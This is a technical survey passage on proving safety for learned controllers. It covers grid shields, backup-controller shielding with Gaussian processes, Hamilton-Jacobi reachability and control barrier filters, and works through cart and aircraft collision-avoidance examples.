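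Borders between actions take up little of the state space. An earlier paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), applied the method to the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The controller had three actions. ReluVal found 344,127 possible actions in 341,523 cells, so at most 2,604 cells, less than 1 percent, allow more than one. Random sampling with 100 points per cell, used in place of ReluVal, missed one action in one cell, which is enough to invalidate a proof.

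The work grows quickly with problem size, as the figures for the three systems show. VerticalCAS, a companion system, advises climbs and descents.

| System | Cells | Processor time to find the advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 341,523 | 73 seconds |
| VerticalCAS | 653,600 | 5.5 hours |
| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 227 hours |

For HorizontalCAS, the proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, about twice the required distance. But it assumes that both aircraft follow the modeled turn rates exactly, and it failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slight deviations. A failed proof doesn't show that the real system is unsafe, since the failure may be a false alarm. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts. The new system tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second in either aircraft's turn rate, but it issued alerts more often. The VerticalCAS proof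 held for deviations of up to 5 feet per second squared around nominal climb and descent accelerations of about 12 to 13, though the guaranteed separation when the aircraft met fell from 390 to 101 feet, just above the limit of 100.

Sensor error made safety harder to prove. Julian and Kochenderfer modeled a position error of up to 5 percent by enlarging each cell before looking up its advisories. Many of the enlarged cells then contained both strong left and strong right turns, whatever the previous advisory had been, and the proof couldn't rule out repeated reversals leading to a collision. In VerticalCAS, a three-second pilot delay caused a similar problem because the system kept reversing advisories that the pilot had not yet followed. Forbidding a second reversal restored the VerticalCAS proof, and they propose the same remedy for sensor error. This remedy limits how often the action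 can jump but not the size of each jump, so it does not reduce L_π.

### Rounding the state before the network runs

Bak and Tran changed the controller so that the borders between advisories fall on the edges of cells. Their version of ACAS Xu rounds the positions, speeds and heading before it runs a network. A given network then produces the same advisory for every state in a cell, so one run is enough to find it, regardless of the network's size.

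The algorithm searches backward from the near collisions. Given a set of unsafe states and a possible last advisory, it computes exactly which states one second earlier lead to that set. This is feasible because the dynamics are linear while the turn rate is fixed. The algorithm then keeps only the cells in which the network gives that advisory. If every cell passes, the set stays whole. Otherwise, the algorithm splits it along the cell edges and follows the pieces that passed. A path that leads back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet is a route from a legitimate starting state to a collision. If every path ends before reaching that range, the rounded system is safe.

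The assumptions favored the system. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded at once, the intruder flew straight at constant speed, and the algorithm checked the separation only once per second. Even so, the search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

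When they let the speeds vary, they could prove safety only if the aircraft carrying the system was fast. The rounded system passed when that aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after 3.7 million checks that took about 32 minutes. It failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000, and finer rounding revealed a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would be unlikely to find that case, in which the aircraft were also converging vertically. In 150 million simulated encounters of this kind, no collision occurred when the aircraft carrying the system flew faster than 343 feet per second.

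In another collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the measured angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. The network's scores are Lipschitz in the angle it receives, but the angle jumps by 2π when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, so the scores are not continuous in the positions of the two aircraft. The score-lead certificate's distance of m/(2L) is therefore valid only for movements that don't cross this line. The networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified take the intruder's position in Cartesian coordinates. They chose these coordinates to get tighter bounds, but the choice also removes the jump.

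Rounding the inputs makes proofs much faster. With both speeds fixed at the values in HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, although their networks were larger. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 hours, but it covers the networks as they are. The rounded controller acts differently in some states, so Bak and Tran's result applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft also rounds. They suggest that rounding could suit certification, since a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, and they expect only a small loss of performance.

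### Choosing actions cell by cell

A shield can use grid cells to decide which actions to allow. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) computes such shields for several systems, including a cruise control that follows another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Each car can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down.

The computation starts with all the cells that contain only safe states. It removes a cell unless at least one action takes every state in the cell into remaining cells, whatever the surroundings do. Each removal can leave other cells without such an action, so the computation repeats this step until no more cells are removed. In each remaining cell, the shield allows every action that meets this condition and no others. The remaining cells form an invariant set, whichever allowed actions the nominal policy chooses.

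For the cart with disturbances of up to 0.005, the exact threshold was 0.895. With cells of width 0.05, the shield lets the cart advance from a cell only if the cell's upper edge plus 0.105 is at most 1. The last such cell ends at 0.85, so the shield turns the cart back from there. Cells of width 0.01 move the threshold to 0.89. The grid therefore shortens the usable track by less than one cell width.

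Such a one-step rule works because the requirement is absolute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that it no longer works when a designer accepts some probability of failure. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two situations, each with a safe and a fatal action, and the accepted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the situations is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both fails with certainty. A shield decides using only the situation that occurred, so it must either block an acceptable policy or allow the unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no shield can always avoid both errors. A grid shield avoids the problem by treating every outcome with a positive probability as possible, which can make it very cautious when rare disturbances are large.

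### Why the controller needs no Lipschitz constant

Suppose that a cell has the center c and that no state in it is farther than r from c. Let the real dynamics F and the model G differ by at most ε, as before, and apply one action u throughout the cell. For any state x in the cell, the distance between the real next state and the model's prediction for the center comes from two differences:

[F(x, u) − F(c, u)] + [F(c, u) − G(c, u)]

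The first is at most L_x·r and the second at most ε. The shield can therefore compute G(c, u), enlarge that point to a ball of radius L_x·r + ε, and allow u if the ball lies within the remaining cells. The error recursion uses the same split, but here both terms of the first difference contain the same action, so L_u and L_π don't appear. As with the shifted threshold, the error doesn't accumulate from step to step. For the cart, a cell of width 0.05 gives a radius of 0.025 + 0.005, which reproduces the threshold of 0.85.

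The quantity L_x·r is a simple *growth bound*, a limit on how far apart two states can be after one step under the same action, given how far apart they started. The shield needs a growth bound for each action on its list, but not for the rule that picks among the actions, which can jump at every cell edge.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) prove this in general in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. They call the link between real states and cells a *feedback refinement relation* if it meets two conditions for every state and every cell linked to it. First, any action that the grid model permits in the cell must be possible in the state. Second, if that action takes the real system to a new state, the grid model must list every cell linked to the new state as a possible successor of the original cell under that action.

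Under these conditions, Reissig and colleagues prove a guarantee for any controller that works with the grid model and is connected to the real system through a component that reports the current cell. The grid model could also have produced every resulting sequence of cells and actions, so a controller that keeps the grid model out of unsafe cells also keeps the real system out of them. The cell-reporting controller need not be continuous and may have a memory, and the proof doesn't require a distance between states. A distance is needed only to compute the successors of a cell, for which they use a growth bound. They also prove a converse, that the link must meet both conditions if the result is to hold for every such controller.

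Requiring both systems to receive the same action is stricter than older methods, which allowed the real system to respond to the model's action with a different one. Choosing that action can require knowing the exact state, and the finished controller may have to contain the whole grid model, with perhaps millions of states and billions of transitions. With a feedback refinement relation, the controller needs only the current cell.

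The same scheme covers imprecise sensors. If a sensor can't distinguish two neighboring cells, the relation links the state to both, and the grid model must list both as successors. For the cart, this lowers the threshold further, as a sensor error of s did when the shield read the position directly.

The proof covers safety and other requirements that can be stated in terms of cells. As with the threshold shield, it doesn't guarantee that the real run stays close to a predicted one.

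### What sampling gives up

Brorholt and colleagues simulated a small grid of starting points in each cell and recorded where they went, instead of using a growth bound. They did this because computing a cell's successors exactly is impossible or far too slow for many of the systems they had in mind. Sampling can miss a successor. For the cart with cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0.8 to 0.9 might have two samples, at 0.825 and 0.875. Under the action +1 and the worst disturbance, these land at 0.93 and 0.98. Both are safe, so the shield allows the action, even though a cart starting at 0.899 can land outside the safe range, at 1.004.

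A growth bound would fix this. No state in the cell is farther than 0.025 from a sample, so enlarging each landing point by L_x·0.025 covers the landing points of all states in the cell. The second sample's enlarged landing point then reaches 1.005, and the shield blocks the action. Without the enlargement, the shield does not guarantee safety, and Brorholt and colleagues call it "not necessarily safe".

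They tested their shields with a policy that chose actions at random, because a trained policy might avoid danger by itself and leave the shield untested. They found no collisions in cruise control, which puts the probability of a safe run at 99.9995 percent or more, with 99 percent confidence. This is strong evidence for a random policy but weaker evidence for a learned one, which may repeatedly return to exactly the states where a successor is missing, for example because following closely earns a higher reward.

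They compared sampling with the rigorous tool JuliaReach on a different system, a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. JuliaReach took 41 hours to produce a shield that is safe by construction. Sampling four points per dimension took 19 minutes on the same grid, and the two shields largely agreed. On a coarser grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that allowed an unsafe run. JuliaReach could not find a shield on that grid, possibly because its estimates were too conservative.

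Both methods require much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving the width of the cells in k dimensions multiplies their number by 2^k. In cruise control, which has three dimensions, reducing the width from 1 to 0.5 raised the number of cells by a factor of about eight, from about 190,000 to 1.5 million. The finer grid was necessary because at width 1 the computation classified even the starting state as unsafe. The number of simulations also grows with dimension, since sampling n points per dimension takes n^k simulations for every cell and action. The usual model of a quadrotor has twelve state variables. Ten cells along each would give a trillion cells, and halving their width would multiply that number by 4,096 but only halve the term L_x·r.

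The shield's overrides also affect performance, and the effect depends on whether the policy was trained with the shield. Brorholt and colleagues trained one cruise-control policy without the shield, which they added afterward, and another that could choose only allowed actions from the start. The first had an average cost of 11,371 and the second 6,912, which is 39 percent less. A policy trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later blocks, so each override disrupts the strategy it learned. When several actions were allowed at an override, choosing among them to minimize later overrides cut the average number of overrides from 13.5 to 11.4 but raised the cost by almost 4 percent.

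### Interpolating between stored actions

One way around the grid is to store individual safe actions and fill in the states between them. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, do this for an aircraft wing that bends in turbulence. Each entry in their database holds a state x̄, an action ū and a next state that they have verified as safe. In a new state x, the filter averages the actions stored for nearby states, giving more weight to closer ones, and obtains an action u*. If T is the time step, the new next state differs from the stored one by at most

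(1 + T·L_x)·|x − x̄| + T·L_u·|u* − ū|,

where L_x and L_u are now the Lipschitz constants of the state's rate of change. The filter applies u* if, for every neighbor it used, this bound is smaller than the distance from the stored next state to the edge of the safe set. Otherwise it falls back on a cautious default action or retrains the policy for the current state.

The second term of this bound contains L_u, which the grid shield did not need. Kostelac and colleagues never assume a Lipschitz policy, but this term is small only if neighboring entries hold similar actions. If the stored actions come from a policy with Lipschitz constant L_π, and all the neighbors lie within a distance ρ of the new state, then |u* − ū| is at most 2L_π·ρ. The whole bound becomes (1 + T·L_x + 2T·L_u·L_π)·ρ, which contains the product L_u·L_π from the error recursion. Where the stored actions jump, adding more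 entries doesn't shrink the second term.

Suppose that the undisturbed cart's database holds +1 at 0.899, with next state 0.999, and −1 at 0.901, with next state 0.801. At 0.900 the filter averages them to zero, so the cart would stay at 0.900, which is safe. But the bound around the first entry is 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101, and that entry's next state is only 0.001 from the limit, so the filter rejects the action. The filter therefore remains safe despite a jump in the stored actions, provided that the fallback is safe, but it has to use the fallback along the whole switching surface, however dense the database is.

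The guarantee also depends on constants that Kostelac and colleagues estimate during operation by perturbing the state slightly and observing how the dynamics respond. This measures the slope at one point, but the true constant may be larger between that point and the stored neighbor. The perturbation requires an onboard model of the dynamics, although they present the filter as model-free. The bound also compares two steps under the same disturbance, while the actual turbulence can differ from the turbulence in the database.

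In 1,000 simulated runs, the wing's average overshoot was 0.0069 meters with the combined controller, compared with 0.0080 for a conventional predictive controller and 0.0081 for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone usually changed the command by the largest permitted step, much like a bang-bang policy, while the combined controller's median step was 3.4 percent of that limit. The results do not include how often the filter used its fallback.

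## Switching to a backup controller on a learned dynamics model

A grid shield computes in advance which actions to allow in every cell, so the number of cells limits it to machines with few state variables. A shield can instead check only the current state while the machine is running. Before allowing an action, it simulates the result and tests whether a backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced this method for machines with known dynamics and no randomness.

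### Always keeping a way to stop

Suppose the cart from the double-integrator example is heading for a wall at 1 meter per second. It can accelerate or brake at 1 meter per second squared, and the shield checks its action every 0.1 seconds. The nominal policy always accelerates. One more step of acceleration would carry the cart 0.105 meters and raise its speed to 1.1 meters per second, and braking from that speed takes another 0.605 meters. The shield therefore allows the acceleration if the wall is more than 0.71 meters away, and otherwise it brakes. At that distance the commanded acceleration switches between 1 and -1, so the jump size is 2.

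Bastani calls a state *recoverable* if the backup controller can bring the machine from that state into an invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. For the cart, the invariant set contains the states in which it is at rest short of the wall. The shield simulates one step of the nominal policy and then up to N steps of the backup. It allows the nominal action if the state after the first step is recoverable. The cart needs 11 steps to stop from a speed of 1.1, so a shield with N = 5 would block the acceleration even when the wall is far away.

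In the safety proof, the machine starts in the invariant set, where the backup controller keeps it safe. The shield allows a nominal action only after finding a safe route from the next state. If the shield blocks the following action, the machine takes that route. The proof doesn't use a Lipschitz constant for the nominal or the shielded policy because it involves only a single run, with no comparison between neighboring states.

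The backup controller may also be discontinuous. Bastani builds it from a recovery policy, which can come from reinforcement learning, and a second controller that takes over near an equilibrium, such as a walking robot standing upright. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics with a shield that keeps its current backup plan from one step to the next, so the applied action depends on the machine's history as well as its state. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this extension relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee.

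### Predicting with a Gaussian process

The shield of Goodall and Belardinelli learns the dynamics from data. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a method of fitting a function that returns a normal distribution for each input instead of a single number. The mean is the prediction, and the variance is larger where there is little data. The shield's check, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has four steps:

1. Start from the sensor reading, with the known variance of the sensor noise.
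2. Predict the distribution of the state for N steps, using the nominal action once and the backup controller after that.
3. At each step, draw an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the states within z standard deviations.
4. Allow the nominal action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise apply the backup.

The algorithm as printed leaves the nominal action out of the prediction, although the paper's definition of a recoverable state includes it. A cart moving at 1 meter per second can stop in 0.5 meters if it brakes immediately, so a check that simulated only braking would let it accelerate when it is 0.6 meters from the wall, and it would crash.

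A normal distribution doesn't stay normal when it passes through a nonlinear model, so at each step the method calculates the mean and covariance of the result and replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This is called moment matching. The calculation has a closed form because the backup controller is linear. Simulating random runs would also work, but ruling out a failure probability above 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 runs per check. For a pole balanced on a cart and a horizon of 20 steps, the closed form took 1.7 seconds, while even 5,000 simulated runs took 36 seconds. Both are probably too slow to balance a physical pole.

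Theorem 3.1 extends the safety checks at each step to a guarantee for a whole run. It assumes that the backup controller keeps the system inside its invariant set, that this set is safe and that the run starts inside it. The check at time t has a tolerance ε_t, the accepted probability that the nominal action followed by the backup would fail. A run can become unsafe only if one of these plans fails, so the probability that it does is at most the sum of the tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per check, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 0.98, and a run of 1,000 steps with at least 0.90. If the tolerances shrink fast enough over time, a single bound covers runs of any length.

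Theorem 4.1 connects the ellipsoids to those tolerances. It assumes that the dynamics and the backup controller are Lipschitz, but not the nominal or shielded policy. The nominal action is already fixed when the shield makes its prediction, so in the first step uncertainty about the state spreads only through the dynamics, by a factor of at most L_x. In later steps the factor is at most L_x + L_u·L_b, where L_b is the Lipschitz constant of the backup. The prediction always uses the backup after the first step, so it doesn't include the switch between the two controllers. It would include the switch only if it also predicted the shield's later decisions.

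In practice the backup usually shrinks the uncertainty. In one test task, a moving point must avoid an obstacle, and its backup controller has a Lipschitz constant of 30.6. But the action has little effect on the velocity in a single step, so the closed loop multiplies an error in velocity by 0.85, whereas the general formula would give a factor of 1.15.

### Testing the other assumptions

An inaccurate model can invalidate the proof, though the jump at the switch does not. Suppose the cart's brakes are 20 percent weaker than the model predicts, and the model's estimated uncertainty is low. At 0.72 meters from the wall, the shield allows the cart to accelerate because the model predicts that it will need 0.71 meters to stop. The cart actually needs 0.86 meters and hits the wall.

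Theorem 4.1 rules this out by assuming that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that for some number β, the true next state differs from the predicted mean by at most β times the total variance, with probability at least 1 − δ. As worded, this assumption excludes little, because some β satisfies it whenever the errors are bounded and the variance stays above a positive value. The proof needs ellipsoids wide enough to cover the model's errors, but β doesn't appear in the formula for their size.

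The theorem also assumes that the true distributions are close enough to normal that skewness and other higher moments are negligible. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this by drawing 5,000 samples per step from the fitted model. The distributions mostly passed for the pole and the mountain car. In the obstacle tasks, they failed at every step from 12 to 20. Step 20 was the last one tested, though three of these tasks require a horizon of 40. The departures from normality were small, and a test with this many samples detects even slight ones. Because the samples came from the model, they show how well moment matching approximates the model's predictions, not how well the model fits the real system. Also, 5,000 samples are too few to check the approximation well for events with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

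The size of the ellipsoids raises a further problem. The method sets z to the value that a one-dimensional normal variable exceeds with probability ε_t, which is 3.72 for a tolerance of 0.0001. An ellipsoid of that radius misses much more of the distribution in higher dimensions. In four dimensions the missing probability is

e^(−z²/2)·(1 + z²/2) ≈ 0.008,

or about eighty times the tolerance. In eleven dimensions it is about 24 percent. Covering 99.99 percent would take a radius of 4.85 in four dimensions and about 6.1 in eleven. The paper's claim that the ellipsoids enclose the trajectory with probability 1 − ε_t is therefore wrong.

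The error matters less than these figures suggest, because most of the missing probability lies in harmless directions. If a convex obstacle doesn't touch the ellipsoid, a flat surface can separate the two, and the probability beyond that surface is at most 0.0001. The one-dimensional value is therefore correct for a single obstacle or limit at a single moment. But each check covers several limits and many moments. The pole task has four limits, two on the cart's position and two on the pole's angle, so over 20 steps the probabilities can add up to 0.008 per check. Over 200 checks the sum exceeds 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual risk is much lower, since most ellipsoids stay well clear of the limits. Raising z to about 4.7 would bring the sum for one check back to 0.0001, but it would make the ellipsoids about a quarter wider.

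The invariant set is the assumption that the experiments satisfy least well. The method is meant for unknown dynamics, but it takes the backup controller and its invariant set as given, and for the tests Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backups from the simulators' dynamics. For the pole and the mountain car, reachability software computed the invariant sets. The other tasks used simpler choices:

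- In two road tasks, the speed must stay below 0.01, and the paper takes the whole safe set as invariant. With the values it lists for the one-dimensional road, the backup controller removes only 0.00014 of speed per step at the limit, while a disturbance can add 0.001. The backup can therefore leave the set. Full braking would remove 0.002 and keep the speed within the limit.
- In the four obstacle tasks, the paper takes the entire state space as invariant, including the obstacles, and relies on the point coming to rest within N steps. But the backup controls only the velocity, so the point can go on drifting. In the first of these tasks, a constant disturbance of the largest permitted size would move it by about 0.013 per step, and nothing in the backup steers it away from an obstacle.

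Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover either group of tasks as described, so their safety record is experimental evidence only.

### Safe results and a robot that stands still

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with MPS, DMPS, CPO and PPO-Lag on ten tasks, with five training runs each. MPS is Bastani's method, and DMPS is a later extension of it. Both use the exact dynamics, and their tests had no disturbances or sensor noise. CPO and PPO-Lag are learning algorithms that limit unsafe behavior only on average. The table gives the mean return at the end of training, with the probability of a safe run in parentheses for CPO and PPO-Lag. For the shield, MPS and DMPS, that probability was 1.000 on every task.

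| Task | Stated safety bound | Recovery shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, balancing | 0.98 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Pole, moving | 0.98 | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 0.90 | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Obstacle 1 | 0.98 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
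| Obstacle 2 | 0.98 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Obstacle 3 | 0.98 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) |
| Obstacle 4 | 0.98 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) |
| Road, 1D | 0.99 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Road, 2D | 0.99 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

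The stated bounds come from Theorem 3.1 and leave out δ, the probability that the model is not calibrated. The text beside the table gives the tolerance as 0.00001, but the bounds of 0.98 and 0.90 match 0.0001, the value in the paper's list of settings.

The recovery shield had the highest return among the three fully safe methods, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks. With only five runs per task, some of these leads could be due to chance. On the third obstacle task, for example, the shield's return was 4.7 with a standard error of 6.4, and DMPS's was 4.3 with a standard error of 5.9. Staying safe greatly reduced the return when the cart had to move while balancing the pole. The shield's return there was about a fifth of CPO's, and 2 percent of CPO's runs were unsafe.

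The safety figures are from the end of training. Early on, while the model was poorly calibrated, the shielded system violated the safety limits. This is consistent with Theorem 4.1, whose guarantee holds only once the model is calibrated, but a designer who wants to train on a real machine needs protection most during that early period. Without the shield, the nominal policy remained unsafe even after training.

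Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state. The shield overrode the nominal policy at every step, so the robot never hopped. Its return of 1,000 is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable because the invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement. In the extreme case Bastani describes, the invariant set contains only equilibrium points and the backup has no recovery policy, so the robot can never leave its starting point.

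Goodall and Belardinelli did not prove that this tiny set was invariant. They enlarged a candidate set step by step and tested each size with 256 simulated runs. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, far above the tolerance of 0.01 percent.

### Hamilton-Jacobi shields

A larger safe region requires a better backup controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the best one, along with the largest set of states from which it can keep the machine safe. For each state, the method finds how close the machine would come to the unsafe set if the controller acted optimally against the worst permitted disturbance. For the cart approaching the wall without disturbances, this margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, v²/2. The shield lets the nominal policy act while the margin is positive and brakes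 fully when it reaches zero. The margin varies continuously with the state, even though the action jumps at the switch.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* combined such a shield with an approximate model and refined the safety analysis as new data arrived. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the shield to model errors, making it more conservative where local errors affect safety. For example, if the cart's brakes were 10 percent weaker than modeled, the braking threshold at 1 meter per second would have to increase from 0.50 to 0.56 meters. Lu and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 2, in the real world and report that it needed minimal human intervention. As with the threshold shield, correcting for model error makes the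 switch happen earlier but does not remove the jump.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shield that combines this approach with a check during operation. The shield allows one step of the task policy only if another controller could then keep the system safe for a fixed time under any disturbance. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same check, but with a probability instead of the worst case.

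Computing the exact margin requires a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. A neural network can approximate the margin for larger systems, but Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that its errors can go in either direction, so it may classify an unsafe state as safe. They train their network so that the remaining errors are on the cautious side. On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, this produced a markedly lower collision rate than other methods did.

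### Counting the shield as part of the environment

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a *filtered* environment that includes the safety filter. In state s the policy proposes an action a, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the original dynamics give the next state from s and φ(s, a). Because the override is part of the environment, the policy itself can be smooth.

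The jump has moved from the policy to the dynamics. In the first threshold example, the nominal policy always chooses +1, so L_π is now zero instead of infinite. But the filtered dynamics jump at 0.9, which makes L_x infinite. The closed-loop map from one position to the next is unchanged.

Filtered dynamics can also be discontinuous in the action. Oh and colleagues call a filter *perfect* if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can remain safe. Suppose a cart is at 0.95 and the limit is 1. A perfect filter allows the action 0.49, which moves the cart to 0.999, but must replace the action 0.51, which would move it to 1.001. If the replacement is −1, the cart lands at 0.85, so its next position jumps as the action crosses 0.5, and L_u is infinite here too.

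None of this affects what Oh and colleagues prove. They assume bounded rewards, a start inside the safe set and a perfect filter, and require the dynamics and the filter to be measurable, a much weaker condition than continuity. Under these assumptions, training is always safe, and a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered environment is nearly as good as the best policy that never violates the safety limits, provided it runs with the same filter. The theorem covers a single system, so it doesn't bound the effect of differences between a model and a real machine.

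Their experiments used approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables. In one task the car had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup, much as Bastani's does, and had no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a learned safety margin and had some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned returns at least as high as those trained without one.

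When a second program learns a model from the shielded system, the actions it records determine whether the model has to fit the jump. If it records the proposed actions, it has to fit dynamics with jumps. Gaussian processes are poorly suited to this because the usual versions assume a smooth function. Goodall and Belardinelli record the action the shield applied, so their model learns the original dynamics. Oh and colleagues store the proposed action, which causes no such difficulty because their learning algorithm doesn't fit a dynamics model.

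Moving a policy from a filtered simulator to a filtered machine creates another problem if each filter uses its own system's dynamics. Suppose the real cart travels 0.002 farther per step than the simulated one. At 0.95, the action 0.49 passes the simulator's filter and takes the simulated cart to 0.999. The real filter overrides the same action because it would take the real cart to 1.001, and the real cart ends up near 0.85. The model error of 0.002 therefore produces a gap of about 0.15 between the two carts in a single step. Using the simulator's filter on the real cart would keep the gap at 0.002 but let the cart cross the limit. A common filter with a safety margin of at least 0.002 avoids both problems.

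Training under a filter can nevertheless make the value function smoother. With the threshold shield, a reward equal to the cart's position and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always choosing +1 fell by about 1 at the threshold. Under a perfect filter, a trained policy can move the cart to just below the limit and hold it there. The best achievable value then changes by at most ten times the change in position, so it is Lipschitz even though the filtered dynamics are not. The DeepMDP bound could apply to this policy, provided the simulator and the real cart share a filter that keeps the one-step error small.

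## Filters that make the smallest safe correction

When the cart was at 0.95, the perfect filter allowed the action 0.49 but replaced 0.51 with −1, even though changing it to 0.49 would have been enough. Many safety filters avoid such large overrides by choosing, among the actions that satisfy a safety condition, the one closest to the nominal action. The correction then usually grows from zero as the machine approaches the limit, so the action need not jump, and a Lipschitz constant often, but not always, exists.

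### Barrier functions and their quadratic programs

The safety condition usually comes from a *control barrier function*. Let h be a function of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states, such as the distance to a limit. (The limit itself counts as safe in this section.) Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, call h a control barrier function if every state has an action for which

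(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. Near the limit h may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

In each state, the filter looks for the action that satisfies this inequality and lies closest to the nominal action. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the inequality is linear too, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, a standard type that computers solve quickly. The correction is the smallest one only for the chosen h and α. A more cautious α makes the filter intervene earlier. (Predictive filters, the subject of the next section, correct a whole planned trajectory.)

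For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is h(x') ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), so that each step uses up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance. Here γ is a design parameter between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. For the cart with x' = x + 0.1u and h = 1 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ 10γ(1 − x). If the nominal policy always chooses +1, the filtered action is

u = min(1, 10γ(1 − x)).

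With γ = 0.5, the filter leaves the action unchanged below 0.8 and above that reduces it linearly from +1 to zero at the limit.

### A correction that opposes the deviation

The filtered policy has L_π = 5, so the error recursion gives a growth factor of 1 + 0.1·5 = 1.5. But while the filter is active, the next position is x + 0.1·5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x, so the true closed-loop constant is 0.5. If the model is wrong by 0.001 per step, the recursion bounds the gap after 20 steps by 6.65, while the true constant bounds it by 0.002.

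For any γ, the recursion gives a factor of 1 + γ, but the true constant is 1 − γ. A cart that is slightly too far forward gets a slightly smaller action, which pulls it back toward the other run. The recursion multiplies the sizes of the slopes and ignores their signs, so it counts this correction as pushing the runs apart. Its bound is therefore loosest for the filters that remove errors fastest.

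| γ | Filter acts above | Factor from recursion | True factor | Recursion's bound after 20 steps | True bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.65 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 1,049 | 0.001 |

With the model at 0.900 and the real cart at 0.899, the threshold shield widened the gap from 0.001 to 0.199. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 moves them to 0.950 and 0.9495, which halves the original gap to 0.0005.

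Performance forecasts also improve. Below 0.8 the cart advances by 0.1, so the closed-loop Lipschitz constant is at most 1 everywhere. With a reward equal to the position and a discount factor of 0.9, the filtered policy's value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The DeepMDP bound therefore applies to this policy, although it did not apply to the threshold shield.

In more than one dimension, a single barrier shrinks errors only in the direction it controls. When a drone flies beside a wall, the filter corrects its distance from the wall but leaves any position error along the wall. The true Lipschitz constant must then be computed from the slope of the whole closed-loop map.

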